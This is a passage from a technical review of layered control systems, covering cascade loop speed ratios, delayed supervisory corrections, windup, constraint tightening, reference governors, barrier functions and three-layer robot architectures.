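τ1 > τ2τ3/(τ2 + τ3)

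With a flow loop of 75 seconds and a thermometer lag of 60 seconds, the limit is 33 seconds, far below the temperature loop's 5 minutes. Dividing both sides by τ2 shows that the speed ratio must exceed τ3/(τ2 + τ3), which is always less than 1. So with this one extra lag, any upper loop slower than the lower one is stable, though not necessarily well behaved. If all three time constants are 5 minutes, each swing is 36% as large as the one before, compared with 3% without the thermometer lag. The ratios in the rules of thumb are therefore well above the stability limit in this model, and following them mainly prevents overshoot and leaves room for error.

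A pure delay is more dangerous than a lag because no part of the response arrives until the delay has passed. If the measurement arrives after a delay θ, τ1 must exceed 2θ/π, or about 0.64θ, even if the lower loop responds instantly. For a laboratory sample that takes two hours, τ1 must exceed 76 minutes. A faster valve would not help, and the loop could be unstable even with a speed ratio in the hundreds.

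### Reviews at intervals and old data

A person who checks a system now and then doesn't adjust it continuously as these models assume. The following is a new worked example rather than a published result. A supervisor reviews the tank at regular intervals, and at each review changes the setpoint of the lower loop by a fraction K of the error. The lower loop settles completely before the next review. If e_n is the error at review n, then

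e_(n+1) = e_n − K·e_n = (1 − K)·e_n

The error shrinks if 1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so the process is stable for 0 < K < 2. With K = 1 the supervisor removes the whole error in one step. With K = 1.5, an error of 4 °C becomes −2, then 1, then −0.5.

If the supervisor's readings are one review old, the correction depends on the previous error:

e_(n+1) = e_n − K·e_(n−1)

If the error changes by a factor z at each review, then z² − z + K = 0. Both solutions have magnitude below 1 only if 0 < K < 1, so using data one review old halves the range of stable corrections. In the table, a disturbance makes the tank 4 °C too cold just before review 0, and the supervisor first sees the error at review 1.

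| K | Review 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −5 | 7 | 14.5 |

The correction that was perfect with fresh data, K = 1, now makes the tank alternate between too cold and too hot forever. At review 2 the error is zero, but the supervisor sees the 4 °C error from review 1 and corrects it again. To avoid overshoot, K must be at most 1/4, because the solutions for z are real only when 1 − 4K is zero or positive. This is the rule of four again, since a supervisor who corrects a quarter of the error at each review needs about four intervals to remove most of it.

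The limit on K falls further as the data get older, to 0.62 for readings two reviews old and 0.28 for readings five reviews old. Suppose reports take a week to arrive and the supervisor switches from weekly to daily reviews. The reports are now seven reviews old instead of one, so K has to stay below about 0.21 instead of 1. A supervisor who reviews the tank more often but keeps the same K can therefore destabilize it.

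K also depends on how well the supervisor understands the process. If the tank responds twice as strongly as expected, an intended K of 0.6 is really 1.2. At that value, the loop is stable with fresh data but unstable with data one review old.

Reviewing too early has a similar effect even when the readings are fresh. Suppose the supervisor asks for 10 °C more, then adds the whole remaining error to the setpoint at every review. The temperature overshoots by about 0.2 °C when reviews are four lower-loop time constants apart, but by 2.1 °C when they are only one time constant apart, because each correction then includes warming the lower loop was already about to deliver.

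### Guarantees for more complicated systems

The tank formulas apply to simple linear loops. For larger and nonlinear systems, engineers use singular perturbation theory, which treats the lower layer as almost instantaneous and then works out how fast it really has to be. Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler (2021), in *Sensitivity-Conditioning*, write the two layers as

dx1/dt = f1(x1, x2)
ε·dx2/dt = f2(x1, x2)

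Here x1 is the state of the slow layer, x2 is the state of the fast layer, and f1 and f2 describe how each state changes. The small number ε sets the time scale of the fast layer, so halving ε makes that layer twice as fast. The value of ε is roughly the inverse of the speed ratio, and Skogestad equates ratios of 4 to 10 with ε values of 0.25 to 0.1.

The theory requires that the fast layer settle when the slow one stands still, and that the slow layer be stable if the fast one is always fully settled. If both hold, along with some technical conditions on smoothness and on how quickly the layers settle, the combined system is stable for every ε below some threshold.

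Khalil's textbook *Nonlinear Systems* gives a formula for a safe value. In the simplest case, let x be the slow variable's distance from its target and y the tracking error, the gap between the fast variable and the value at which it would settle. Then find constants for which

rate of change of x²/2 ≤ −α1·x² + β1·|x|·|y|
rate of change of y²/2 ≤ −(α2/ε)·y² + β2·|x|·|y| + γ·y²

The constant α1 is how strongly the upper layer reduces x when tracking is perfect, and α2 is how strongly the lower layer reduces the tracking error when the upper layer stands still. The size of the disturbance that a tracking error causes in the upper layer is β1. In the other direction, β2 and γ are how much the upper layer's movement adds to the tracking error, in proportion to x and to y. The system is stable for every

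ε < α1α2/(α1γ + β1β2)

A lower layer that settles strongly raises this bound, and strong coupling between the layers reduces it.

A small example from Picallo and colleagues shows how conservative the bound can be. They take f1 = x1 − 2x2 and f2 = x1/2 − x2/2, so x1 would grow without limit if x2 did not hold it back. The constants are α1 = 1, α2 = 1/2, β1 = 2, β2 = 1 and γ = 2. With these values the formula guarantees stability for ε below 1/8, but the system is stable for any ε below 1/2. Since τ1 is 1 and τ2 is 2ε, the formula requires a speed ratio τ1/τ2 above 4, although any ratio above 1 is enough. Unlike the two-lag tank, this system is unstable when the ratio is below 1.

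Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, extend the theory to planners that have no time to finish their calculations. Their planner uses model predictive control, but it runs only a few steps of the optimization at each update and ignores the fastest part of the machine. They prove that the whole system remains stable if the planner updates often enough and the part it ignores settles by itself. Their example is a two-link robot arm whose planner ignores the electric current in the motor.

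A supervisor may also switch between controllers instead of changing a setpoint, for example using one controller to warm the tank and another to hold it steady. Switching can cause instability even if each controller is stable alone, since each change may undo some of the progress that the last controller made. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse gave a condition on how often a supervisor can safely switch, using the following quantities:

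- V_p is a measure of how far the system is from its target, suited to controller p. It is zero only at the target.
- λ is a rate at which every controller is sure to reduce its own measure, so that V_p shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt).
- μ, which is at least 1, is the most by which the measure can grow at a switch, so that V_p ≤ μ·V_q for any two controllers p and q.
- N is the number of switches in a period of length t. It must satisfy N ≤ N_0 + t/τ_a, where N_0 allows for an occasional burst and τ_a is the average dwell time, roughly the average time between switches.

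After N switches, the measure is at most μ^N·e^(−λt) times its starting value. It shrinks to zero in the long run if

τ_a > ln μ / λ

If the measure is the square of the temperature error, a loop with a time constant of 5 minutes reduces it at a rate λ of 0.4 per minute. If each switch could increase the measure fourfold, the condition requires an average of at least 3.5 minutes between switches. If all the controllers share one measure, μ is 1 and the supervisor can switch as often as they like. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so switching faster may still be safe.

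### Tests on simulated plants

Franks and Worley (1956), in *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, made an early measurement of how much a second loop helps. They simulated seven processes on an analog computer, which represents physical quantities as voltages. The inner part of each process had a main lag of 10 seconds, and the main lag of the outer part ranged from 0 to 100 seconds. They compared a single controller with two nested ones, usually making 40 to 50 runs to find the best settings for one disturbance. They scored performance by summing the error multiplied by the time since the disturbance, so long-lasting errors counted heavily.

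For a change in setpoint, the nested loops did three times better than a single controller when the outer lag was ten times the inner lag, and five times better when the two were equal. For a disturbance inside the inner loop, such as a change in steam pressure, the advantage grew with the ratio of outer to inner lag and reached 2,000 to 1 at a ratio of 10. With no outer lag, the nested loops did no better than a single controller on setpoint changes and did worse against disturbances in the outer part. The second loop also made little difference at start-up, when the controller's output was at its maximum most of the time in both arrangements.

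These ratios compare the lags of the processes, while the rules of thumb compare loops with their controllers switched on, so the figures don't test the rule of four. A controller can make the inner loop much faster than the process it controls, which helps explain why nesting worked well even with equal lags. The figures do show that the most useful ratio depends on the disturbance, and that an inner loop helps most when the disturbance starts inside it.

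*Tuning of cascade control systems* (Vassnes, 2024), a master's thesis that Skogestad supervised at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tests this more directly. In the main simulations, the upper loop controlled the level in a tank and the lower loop controlled a valve. Vassnes tuned the lower loop to be fast, then searched for the upper time constant with the best average score over 36 versions of the plant. The versions differed in the strength of the valve's response (normal, double or a quarter), the tank's response and the delays. The score combined the total error with the total up-and-down movement of the signals, to penalize oscillation.

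Across seven basic plants, the best speed ratio ranged from 5.5 to 14.1. When the valve's response could fall to a tenth of normal, the best ratio ranged from 8.0 to 18.8. Vassnes concluded that 5 is a better lower bound than 4, and that 10 is sometimes too small. The score worsened steeply when the upper loop was too fast but only gradually when it was too slow, so a larger ratio is safer when in doubt.

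Other results in the thesis weaken the case for a universal minimum of 5. When Vassnes replaced the tank with a process that settles by itself, the best ratios ranged from 2.9 to 8.1, and four of the seven were below 5. The largest ratios arose because delay in the upper process forced the upper loop to slow down, not because the valve loop was slow. In three of the tank cases, the lower loop stayed the same while the delay in the upper process rose from 1 to 2 to 3 time units, and the best ratio rose from 5.5 to 8.4 to 11.2. An engineer should therefore work out how fast the upper loop can safely be from its own delays and uncertainties, and use the ratio of 5 as a further check.

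### Working without a large speed difference

Some processes are too fast for the rule to be met. The pressure in polymer production, for example, can change faster than a valve can move. Skogestad notes that cascade control can work even with a ratio below 1, but advises against it. At such a ratio, the engineer can no longer tune the two loops independently, and changes in the lower process begin to affect the quantity that the upper loop controls.

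The easiest remedy is to retune the loops, making the lower one faster or the upper one slower. McMillan also recommends external reset feedback, which sends the lower loop's measurement back to the upper controller. The upper controller's integral term then builds up only as fast as the lower loop responds. Without this feedback, the term keeps growing while the valve is still moving, and the upper controller greatly overcorrects. These methods prevent the oscillation, though disturbances still cause larger errors than they would with a sufficiently fast lower loop.

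Engineers disagree about whether the lower loop has to be faster. The Indian online course NPTEL's *Other control strategies* teaches that cascade control has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster than the outer one. Brosilow and Joseph (2002), in *Techniques of Model-Based Control*, design cascade control differently, with models of the process inside the controllers, and say this performs better. The general argument is that the speed requirement comes from the usual structure, in which the upper loop sends the lower one only a setpoint, and that a different structure can remove it.

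Picallo and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Their method adds a term to the lower layer that adjusts for the upper layer's movement in advance. The lower layer uses a model to compute how fast x1 is changing and how much its settling point will move as a result, and it starts moving by that amount immediately. In their small example, the settling point is x2 = x1, so the added term is the rate of change of x1. The tracking error y then follows dy/dt = −y/2 however x1 moves, and x1 settles as y approaches zero. Without the added term, the same system is unstable at ε = 1.

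The method requires a good model of both layers, whereas an ordinary cascade needs only a rough one. If the model is somewhat wrong, the resulting errors stay proportional to the model's error under suitable conditions. The extra term can also exceed what the lower layer can deliver, for example by requiring a valve to open beyond 100%. Picallo and colleagues suggest then slowing down the upper layer, which brings back some of the speed difference the method was meant to avoid.

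## What the layers must tell each other: targets, limits and margins

A fast lower loop doesn't help if the upper layer sets a target that the loop can't reach. When the steam pressure is low, the tank's flow controller may open the valve fully and still get less steam than the target set by the temperature controller. Unless the temperature controller receives a signal about the shortfall, it keeps raising the target with no effect.

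Information therefore has to travel both ways. The upper layer sends down setpoints, limits and the range within which the lower layer may act on its own. The lower layer sends back its tracking error. It must also report saturation, meaning a valve or motor has reached its physical limit, and infeasibility, meaning no available action would meet both the target and all the limits.

### One problem split into three layers

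Matni and colleagues show where the tracking error comes from by deriving the layers from a single problem. They start with the problem of finding a control rule that makes a machine carry out a task within the laws of physics and its own limits, which is usually too hard to solve in one piece. They rewrite it using three descriptions of the same motion: a list of regions to pass through, a planned path and the machine's actual path. The rewritten problem is equivalent to the original as long as the three must agree exactly. Dropping that requirement leaves three smaller problems that separate layers can solve at different speeds.

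In their example, a wheeled robot on a square field has to visit a small circle in the centre and then the upper right corner. The top layer divides the field into a 14 by 14 grid and chooses a sequence of cells. The middle layer draws a smooth path through them, using a simple model that ignores which way the robot is facing. The bottom layer steers the robot along the path. The robot can't move sideways, so it can't follow every such path exactly. The gap between the planned path and the robot's actual path is the tracking error.

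The derivation explains a familiar design but doesn't prove it is the best. Matni and colleagues say other ways of splitting the problem are possible, and they leave out disturbances and model errors. They also say engineers still have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers to use or what information the layers should exchange.

### When the valve is already fully open

An example with invented numbers shows what happens without a saturation signal. The feed enters the tank at 20 °C, and 8 kg of steam a minute keeps the water at 60 °C. Each additional kilogram a minute would eventually warm the water by 5 °C, with a time constant of 20 minutes. A proportional-integral temperature controller with K = 0.8 kg/min per °C and τ_I = 20 minutes gives a closed-loop time constant of 5 minutes. A fully open valve normally passes 10 kg a minute, but low pressure reduces this to 7 kg for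 one hour, and the water cools towards 55 °C.

The integral term accumulates the error for the whole hour. By the end, the controller's output corresponds to 20 kg of steam a minute, twice what the valve can pass. Engineers call this buildup integrator windup. When the pressure recovers, the water reaches 60 °C in about 8 minutes. The valve then stays fully open for another 17 minutes, because the accumulated term shrinks only while the water is too hot. The temperature peaks at 66 °C and takes about another hour to return to within half a degree of the setpoint.

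In the simplest anti-windup scheme, the flow controller signals that the valve is fully open, and the temperature controller stops accumulating error until the signal clears. With this scheme, the temperature in the same example peaks at 60.2 °C. The external reset feedback that McMillan recommends for slow lower loops also works here, because the measured steam flow can't exceed what the valve passes.

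Anti-windup prevents the overshoot, but it can't keep the water at 60 °C during the hour of low pressure. The person who chose that temperature also needs to hear that it is out of reach, so they can lower the target or reduce the feed.

### Planning inside tighter limits

Even without saturation, the lower layer never follows a moving target perfectly. If it can guarantee a tracking error of at most ε, the upper layer can allow for the error in advance. (In this section ε is a margin, not the time-scale number used earlier.) Suppose that

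|planned value − actual value| ≤ ε

at all times. If the plan stays at least ε inside every limit, the machine stays within the limits too. Engineers call this constraint tightening. The field in Matni and colleagues' example runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and the bottom layer keeps the robot within 0.05 of its path, so the planner uses only the area from −0.95 to 0.95.

*Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a design method. A slow planner uses a simple model of the machine, and a fast tracking controller uses a detailed one. The method assumes that both models are linear, the controllers can measure every state directly, there are no disturbances, and feedback can stabilize the machine. The detailed model must also be able to reproduce the motions of the simple one.

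To bound the error, they construct a function V of the two models' states that is never smaller than the squared gap between their outputs. The tracking controller makes V shrink whenever it exceeds (γa)², where a is the size of the planner's command and γ is a constant that they compute from the models. If V starts at zero, the gap can therefore never exceed

ε = γ·a_max

where a_max is the largest command the planner may give. A planner that may give stronger commands has to accept a larger tracking error. It must also leave part of the motors' range unused, so that the tracking controller has room for corrections. The tightened limits depend on ε, which depends on a_max, which in turn has to fit the tightened limits, so the designer finds a workable value by trial and error.

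The paper's example is a simulated robot in a maze whose corridors are at least 0.75 units wide. The planner updates once a second and uses a model in which the robot's acceleration can change instantly, although it can actually change only gradually. If the tracking controller runs at least twice a second, ε is at most 0.23. Subtracting this from both sides of the narrowest corridor leaves 0.29 units for planning. If the tracking controller also runs only once a second, ε is 0.83, which leaves no space.

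With two tracking updates a second, the robot reached its goal safely. It strayed most when it changed direction, sometimes leaving the tightened area but never the safe one. The largest gaps came close to ε, so the bound was not overly cautious. In another simulation, without tightened limits, the robot entered the unsafe area. Running the tracking controller faster reduced ε further but also reduced the acceleration available to the planner.

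The proof guarantees that the robot stays within its position limits only at the planner's time steps, which are one second apart here, because the planned path may leave the tightened area between steps. The margin ε covers only the mismatch between the two models, so a real robot would need extra margin for slipping wheels and measurement errors.

### Checking a setpoint before passing it on

A reference governor is a program that sits between the layers and checks each new setpoint before the lower loop receives it. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, describe the classical version. If r is the requested setpoint and g_prev the one now in use, the governor passes on

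g = g_prev + κ·(r − g_prev)

It chooses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which

y_min ≤ y_i ≤ y_max and u_min ≤ u_i ≤ u_max

at every predicted step i. Here y_i and u_i are the outputs and inputs that a model predicts if g stays constant from now on. With κ = 1 the lower loop gets the whole request, and with κ = 0 it keeps the old setpoint.

Suppose someone raises the tank's setpoint from 60 to 70 °C, and the water must never exceed 70.5 °C. With a speed ratio of 1, the loops overshoot by 16% of the step, so the full step would heat the water to 71.6 °C. The governor therefore sets κ to 0.9 and passes on a setpoint of 69 °C. After about 18 minutes the temperature peaks at 70.5 °C, and the governor can then pass on the last degree without exceeding the limit.

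The method is safe because the governor can always keep the old setpoint, which it has already predicted will break no limit. That prediction holds as long as the model is correct and doesn't change. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) extends the guarantee by giving conditions under which limits that hold at every sampling time also hold in between. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) extends it to bounded disturbances, proving that a governor can still enforce limits by tightening the limits in advance.

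Oveissi and Goel study a controller that keeps relearning its model from data. After an update, the new model may predict that even the old setpoint will break a limit, so the governor can no longer fall back on it. Their governor therefore searches a whole range of setpoints instead of only those between the old one and the request. If none of them satisfies every limit, it picks the one with the smallest total predicted violation, with a slight preference for values near the request. The governor enforced the limits in three simulations, one with 100 state variables, but Oveissi and Goel do not prove that it guarantees safety or stability.

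When a request would break a limit, the governor holds the output at the highest safe value until the request changes. The upper layer should receive g as well as send r, because otherwise any integral term above the governor winds up, as it did above the open valve.

### Enforcing limits between slow updates

A planner that checks limits once a second can't prevent a violation halfway through the second. For this, the fast layer can use a control barrier function. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to a wall. The fast controller may then use only commands that satisfy

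dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, so h never becomes negative. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre it must have slowed to half that speed. At each fast step the controller takes the command it would otherwise have given and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. Matni and colleagues note that this calculation is quick enough to run 1,000 times a second on walking robots.

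They also describe a test on a heavy truck with automatic cruise control. The basic safety rule is that the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, must be at least half the speed in km/h, or 45 metres at 90 km/h. The corresponding barrier is h = z − 1.8v, where z is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The ordinary cruise controller let the gap shrink to the point of a collision. The truck kept a safe distance when a refined version of this barrier was added.

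The barrier calculation often uses a simple model to produce a safe velocity, which a lower loop then has to follow. Matni and colleagues prove that this is safe if the velocity error shrinks at a rate c greater than α and the machine starts far enough from the limit. In the simplest case, the starting distance must be at least the initial velocity error divided by c − α. With α = 0.5 per second and an initial error of 0.3 metres per second, this distance is 0.2 metres if c is 2 per second and 1 metre if c is 0.8 per second. A lower loop that corrects errors more slowly therefore needs a larger margin, and if c falls to α, the proof does not apply, however large the margin.

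Limits work best when both layers enforce them. In an experiment that Matni and colleagues report, a four-legged robot had to walk across stepping stones. With barriers in both the planner and the fast controller, it missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with a barrier only in the fast controller and six times with one only in the planner. These are small numbers from one robot, but the result makes sense, since the planner can look ahead and the fast controller can correct a foot in mid-step.

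A barrier also depends on what the motors and brakes can do. A robot that approaches the wall at the highest permitted speed has to brake at α²h. At h = 2 metres, that is 0.5 metres per second squared for α = 0.5, and 18 for α = 3, which is almost twice the acceleration of gravity. If the brakes can't slow the robot that quickly, no command satisfies both the barrier and the motor limits, and the designer has to relax one of them.

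### What a margin costs

The most profitable setting for a plant is often right at a limit, so keeping a distance from the limit costs money. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad give the cost of this distance, called the back-off, as

loss = λᵀε = λ_1·ε_1 + λ_2·ε_2 + …

Each ε_i is the back-off from one limit. Each λ_i, known as a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price, is the extra profit the plant would make if that limit were relaxed by one unit. For a limit that doesn't restrict the plant at its optimum, λ_i is zero and a small margin costs nothing.

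Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 °C and its cooling system can supply at most 500 m³ of water an hour. Each degree is worth $30 an hour, and each m³/h of cooling water is worth $2 an hour. If the operators keep 4 °C and 10 m³/h in reserve, this costs 30·4 + 2·10 = $140 an hour, or about $1.2 million a year. Halving the temperature margin through better control would save about $526,000 a year, while halving the cooling margin would save only about $88,000.

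The formula shows where tight control is worth paying for. If a multiplier is small, the engineer can leave a generous margin and use a simpler controller. Tight control is usually worthwhile for limits on the purity of the most valuable product, because the plant loses money whenever the product is purer than the customer requires.

### How long a supervisor can look away

A margin also buys time. Let M be the distance between the present value and the limit, v the fastest rate at which the value can drift towards the limit, and d the delay between a review and the moment when the correction takes effect. In the worst case the drift starts just after a review. The supervisor first sees it after the review interval T, and it continues for a further time d, so the total drift is v·(T + d). This stays within the margin if

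T + d ≤ M/v

Suppose a storage tank has a margin of 12 m³ before it is full, it can fill by at most 4 m³ an hour, and an operator needs half an hour to reach the valve and close it. The tank could be full in three hours, so the operator must check it at least every two and a half. To check only once in an eight-hour shift, they would need a margin of 4 × 8.5 = 34 m³, or they could restrict the inflow so that the tank fills by at most 1.4 m³ an hour. If the gauge may be off by 2 m³, they must first subtract that from the margin.

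A result in neuroscience supports the bound. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that if disturbances can push a quantity by up to a certain amount at each time step, no controller can keep the worst-case error below that amount multiplied by the delay. Advance warning reduces the effective delay, so an operator who hears about a delivery an hour beforehand can offset up to an hour of it.

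The bound assumes that v stays the same as the drift continues. In an unstable system the deviation feeds its own growth. Matni and colleagues extend the result to a system that multiplies any deviation by a factor a at each step. With a delay of ten steps and disturbances of size 1, delay alone causes a worst-case error of 10 if a = 1, 26 if a = 1.2 and 113 if a = 1.5. If the drift rate is v plus g times the deviation, the condition becomes

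T + d ≤ (1/g)·ln(1 + g·M/v)

With the storage tank's numbers and g = 1 per hour, as might happen in a runaway reaction, the margin lasts 1.4 hours instead of three.

If v is unknown, the bound gives no safe interval. Past records show how fast the value has drifted, which may be well below the worst case. If the storage tank can fill at 8 m³ an hour, it overflows after an hour and a half, an hour before the operator's next visit. The supervisor can make v known by limiting how much the lower layer may change in a given time, as with the restricted inflow. Otherwise a fast automatic device, such as an independent trip that shuts the equipment down, has to enforce the limit. Reviews also can't prevent harm from a single sudden step that crosses the whole margin at once.

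### A fast, crude layer and a slow, accurate one

A mountain biker on a rough trail feels a bump only when the wheel hits it but can see a bend well in advance. Nakahira and colleagues argue that the nervous system handles these disturbances with two loops, using quick but crude reflexes for bumps and slower but more accurate vision for bends.

The eyes are a simple example of this. Your hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second when you move it from side to side with your head still, but only above about 20 when you shake your head and keep your hand still. The reflex that compensates for head movement acts in about 10 milliseconds, while tracking an object by sight takes about 100. The nerve from the balance organ has about 20,000 thick, fast fibres, whereas the optic nerve has about a million thin, slow ones that carry much more detail.

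In their model, a nerve of a given size carries R bits per time step after a delay of T_s steps, with R = 0.1·T_s, so a loop can have more detail only if it accepts more delay. For disturbances of size 1, the worst-case error in a loop without advance warning is

delay + 1/(2^R − 1)

where the second term is the error from crude signals. With enough warning, the delay term disappears. The table applies these formulas to bumps and bends of size 1, for a rider who can see more than 20 steps ahead, and leaves out delays other than those in the nerves.

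| Loops | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Reflexes with a 4-step delay for bumps, vision with a 20-step delay for bends | 7.5 |
| Two loops with the same 5-step delay, about the best identical pair | 9.8 |
| Two loops with a 4-step delay | 10.3 |
| One loop with a 4-step delay and no view of the trail | 14.3 |
| Two loops with a 20-step delay | 20.7 |

The two different loops do better than any identical pair because each suits its own task, an advantage Nakahira and colleagues call a diversity-enabled sweet spot. A slow loop alone would also do badly, since every bump could push the bike for 20 steps before the correction arrived. Nakahira and colleagues compared different pairs of loops with identical pairs, so the row for a single loop extends their formula.

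They tested parts of the model with a driving game in which people steered along a winding trail while a motor jerked the wheel to imitate bumps. If the two loops work separately, the error with both bumps and bends should equal the sum of the errors with each alone. The measured error correlated with this sum at 0.57 and did not differ significantly from it. In a second experiment, with four people, the error from added delay and coarser steering together was also roughly the sum of the errors from each.

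Matni and colleagues call the model "shockingly predictive", which is too strong for this evidence. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the errors are equal. The experiments support treating the loops separately, but they didn't test whether riders with two different loops do better than riders with two identical ones. Matni and colleagues also note that the advantage depends on the task. If the trail changed faster than the rider's vision could follow, the slow layer would have too little warning to plan.

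## Three-layer robot architectures: planning, sequencing and reacting

In a plant, the upper layer mostly sends down numerical setpoints, such as a temperature or a flow rate. A robot that has to fetch something from another room needs instructions like "go through the door", and a step can fail in ways that changing a setpoint can't correct. Around 1990, robot builders arrived at a design that puts a third layer between the slow planner and the fast feedback loops. This middle layer handles many failures without the planner.

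### From sense-plan-act to subsumption

Until about 1985, most AI researchers divided a robot's control program into three stages. A sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a planner worked out a sequence of actions, and an execution system carried them out. Gat explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* why this sense-plan-act design worked badly. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot still went on to the next, in a situation the planner had not foreseen, and researchers ended up chasing robots to press the emergency stop.

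Checking for failures did not solve the problem while planning was slow. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the early 1970s, stopped and planned again when something went wrong. According to *A Control Architecture for Autonomous Mobile Robotics* (Steck, 2009), replanning often took too long to be useful. Laboratories also had to simplify the robots' surroundings. In *New Approaches*, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes how one team lit the walls carefully, fitted dark rubber baseboards and painted each face of the blocks a different colour so that the camera could find the edges.

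In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the program by task instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the second makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Each layer connects sensors to motors through small modules. One module treats each point the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, adds a pull towards the desired heading, and steers the robot in the direction of the combined force.

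A higher layer takes control by replacing a signal inside a lower layer with its own. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. The lower layers run continuously, so the robot still avoids obstacles if a higher layer produces its result late.

Subsumption robots were soon moving quickly around laboratories without collisions. The most capable, Herbert, searched offices for soda cans, but Gat writes that there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Hartley and Pipitone, whose 1991 experiments Gat quotes, blamed the way the layers interact. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a lower layer could require redesigning the whole controller. In a cascade, by contrast, the upper loop only changes the lower loop's setpoint.

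Brooks's followers also avoided storing information, since stored information can be out of date. But sensors can be wrong too. A smooth wall may reflect a sonar pulse away from the sensor, so the sensor misses it, and a robot with no memory may then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier.

Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected foam cups, kept the layers, but its higher layers supplied inputs to the lower ones instead of overriding their results. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing, although Herbert's task was harder than theirs. Their one serious limitation was that someone had to rewrite the program to give them a different task.

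### Three layers, divided by what they store

At least three groups solved this problem at about the same time by putting a planner on top and a sequencing layer between it and the feedback loops. Jonathan Connell's version was SSS and Gat's was ATLANTIS. Bonasso's group developed what became 3T, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*.

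The middle layer of ATLANTIS and 3T comes from Firby (1987), who proposed reactive action packages, or RAPs, in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*. A RAP describes several ways to reach one goal and when to use each. In an example from Bonasso and colleagues, a RAP for docking with a spacecraft uses a magnet if the hull is magnetic and a gripper if it is not. The RAP then waits for a signal that the robot has docked.

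Gat sees the similarity between the three designs as evidence that the division is natural. Bonasso and colleagues say that ATLANTIS and 3T grew out of the same work, which weakens this evidence. Gat also justifies having exactly three layers by saying that robot programs store three kinds of information. The table uses the names from ATLANTIS and the cycle times from 3T.

| Layer | What it stores | Cycle time | Typical job |
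|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Little or nothing | Milliseconds | Follow a wall without hitting anything |
| Sequencer | What the robot has done and how it turned out | Tenths of a second | Choose the next behaviour |
| Deliberator | Predictions, such as a plan | Seconds to tens of seconds | Search for a route |

The controller may briefly store information, such as the fact that the robot has just hit an obstacle, but this information must expire after a fixed time so that an error can't last. Each of its calculations must finish within a short, fixed time. The sequencer may store as much as it needs but must not search through possible futures, because a search could take too long. The deliberator may search for as long as necessary, and the robot can change behaviour several times before the result arrives.

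These layers differ in speed by a factor of roughly ten or more, but for a different reason than nested control loops do. The rule of four gives a lower loop time to settle, whereas Gat's division keeps long calculations from delaying short ones. Whether a calculation counts as long depends on how quickly the surroundings change. If they changed very slowly, or the planner were very fast, the controller could do the planning itself.

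Bonasso and colleagues also consider how much data a job needs when choosing its layer. The link between the bottom and middle layers carries only short commands and event signals, so image processing belongs at the bottom. A procedure that people may want to change while the robot is running belongs higher up, because the skills at the bottom have to be compiled in advance.

### An errand with a blocked door

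One of the 3T robots, at the MITRE Corporation, had to travel from a laboratory to the building's elevator. The planner divided the trip into legs, such as leaving through the laboratory door and following the hall. For each leg, the sequencer chose a RAP, which switched on the necessary skills and monitors for events such as reaching the end of the hall. The skills then steered the robot by sonar and could avoid a box beside the wall without signaling the planner.

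A blocked doorway is different because the robot cannot get through by steering. The monitor reports the blockage to the sequencer, and if none of the available RAPs gets the robot past it, the planner looks for another route and checks whether the detour would make the robot miss a deadline. If the detour is too long, the robot abandons the errand and returns to report the failure.

The sequencer can deal with some blocked doors without involving the planner. At a robot contest in 1993, Gat's robot Alfred, which came second, had to escape from an office whose door could be in any of three places and would stay shut for the first minute or more. The sequencer pointed Alfred at one of the places and switched on a behaviour that held this heading while avoiding obstacles. If Alfred was still inside when a time limit ran out, the sequencer tried the next place. The sequencer only had to keep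 a record of which places it had tried.

In the other event, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but not its starting position. It followed the walls and recorded its turns until the deliberator could match them to a single place on the map. The deliberator then planned the route. Alfred was the only robot to finish, though someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for that. One person wrote all the contest code in three days, using very simple search methods. Gat credits the sequencer for this, because it left the deliberator with only small problems to solve.

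### Failures that the robot can detect

In these examples, the planner leaves the hallway to the lower layers and becomes involved only when one of them detects a failure it can't correct, so undetected failures don't reach the planner. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (Gat, 1992) adopts Firby's term "cognizant failure" for a failure that the system can detect. The aim is to design behaviours that may fail but almost never fail without detecting it, so that the sequencer can try something else. This is much easier than designing behaviours that never fail.

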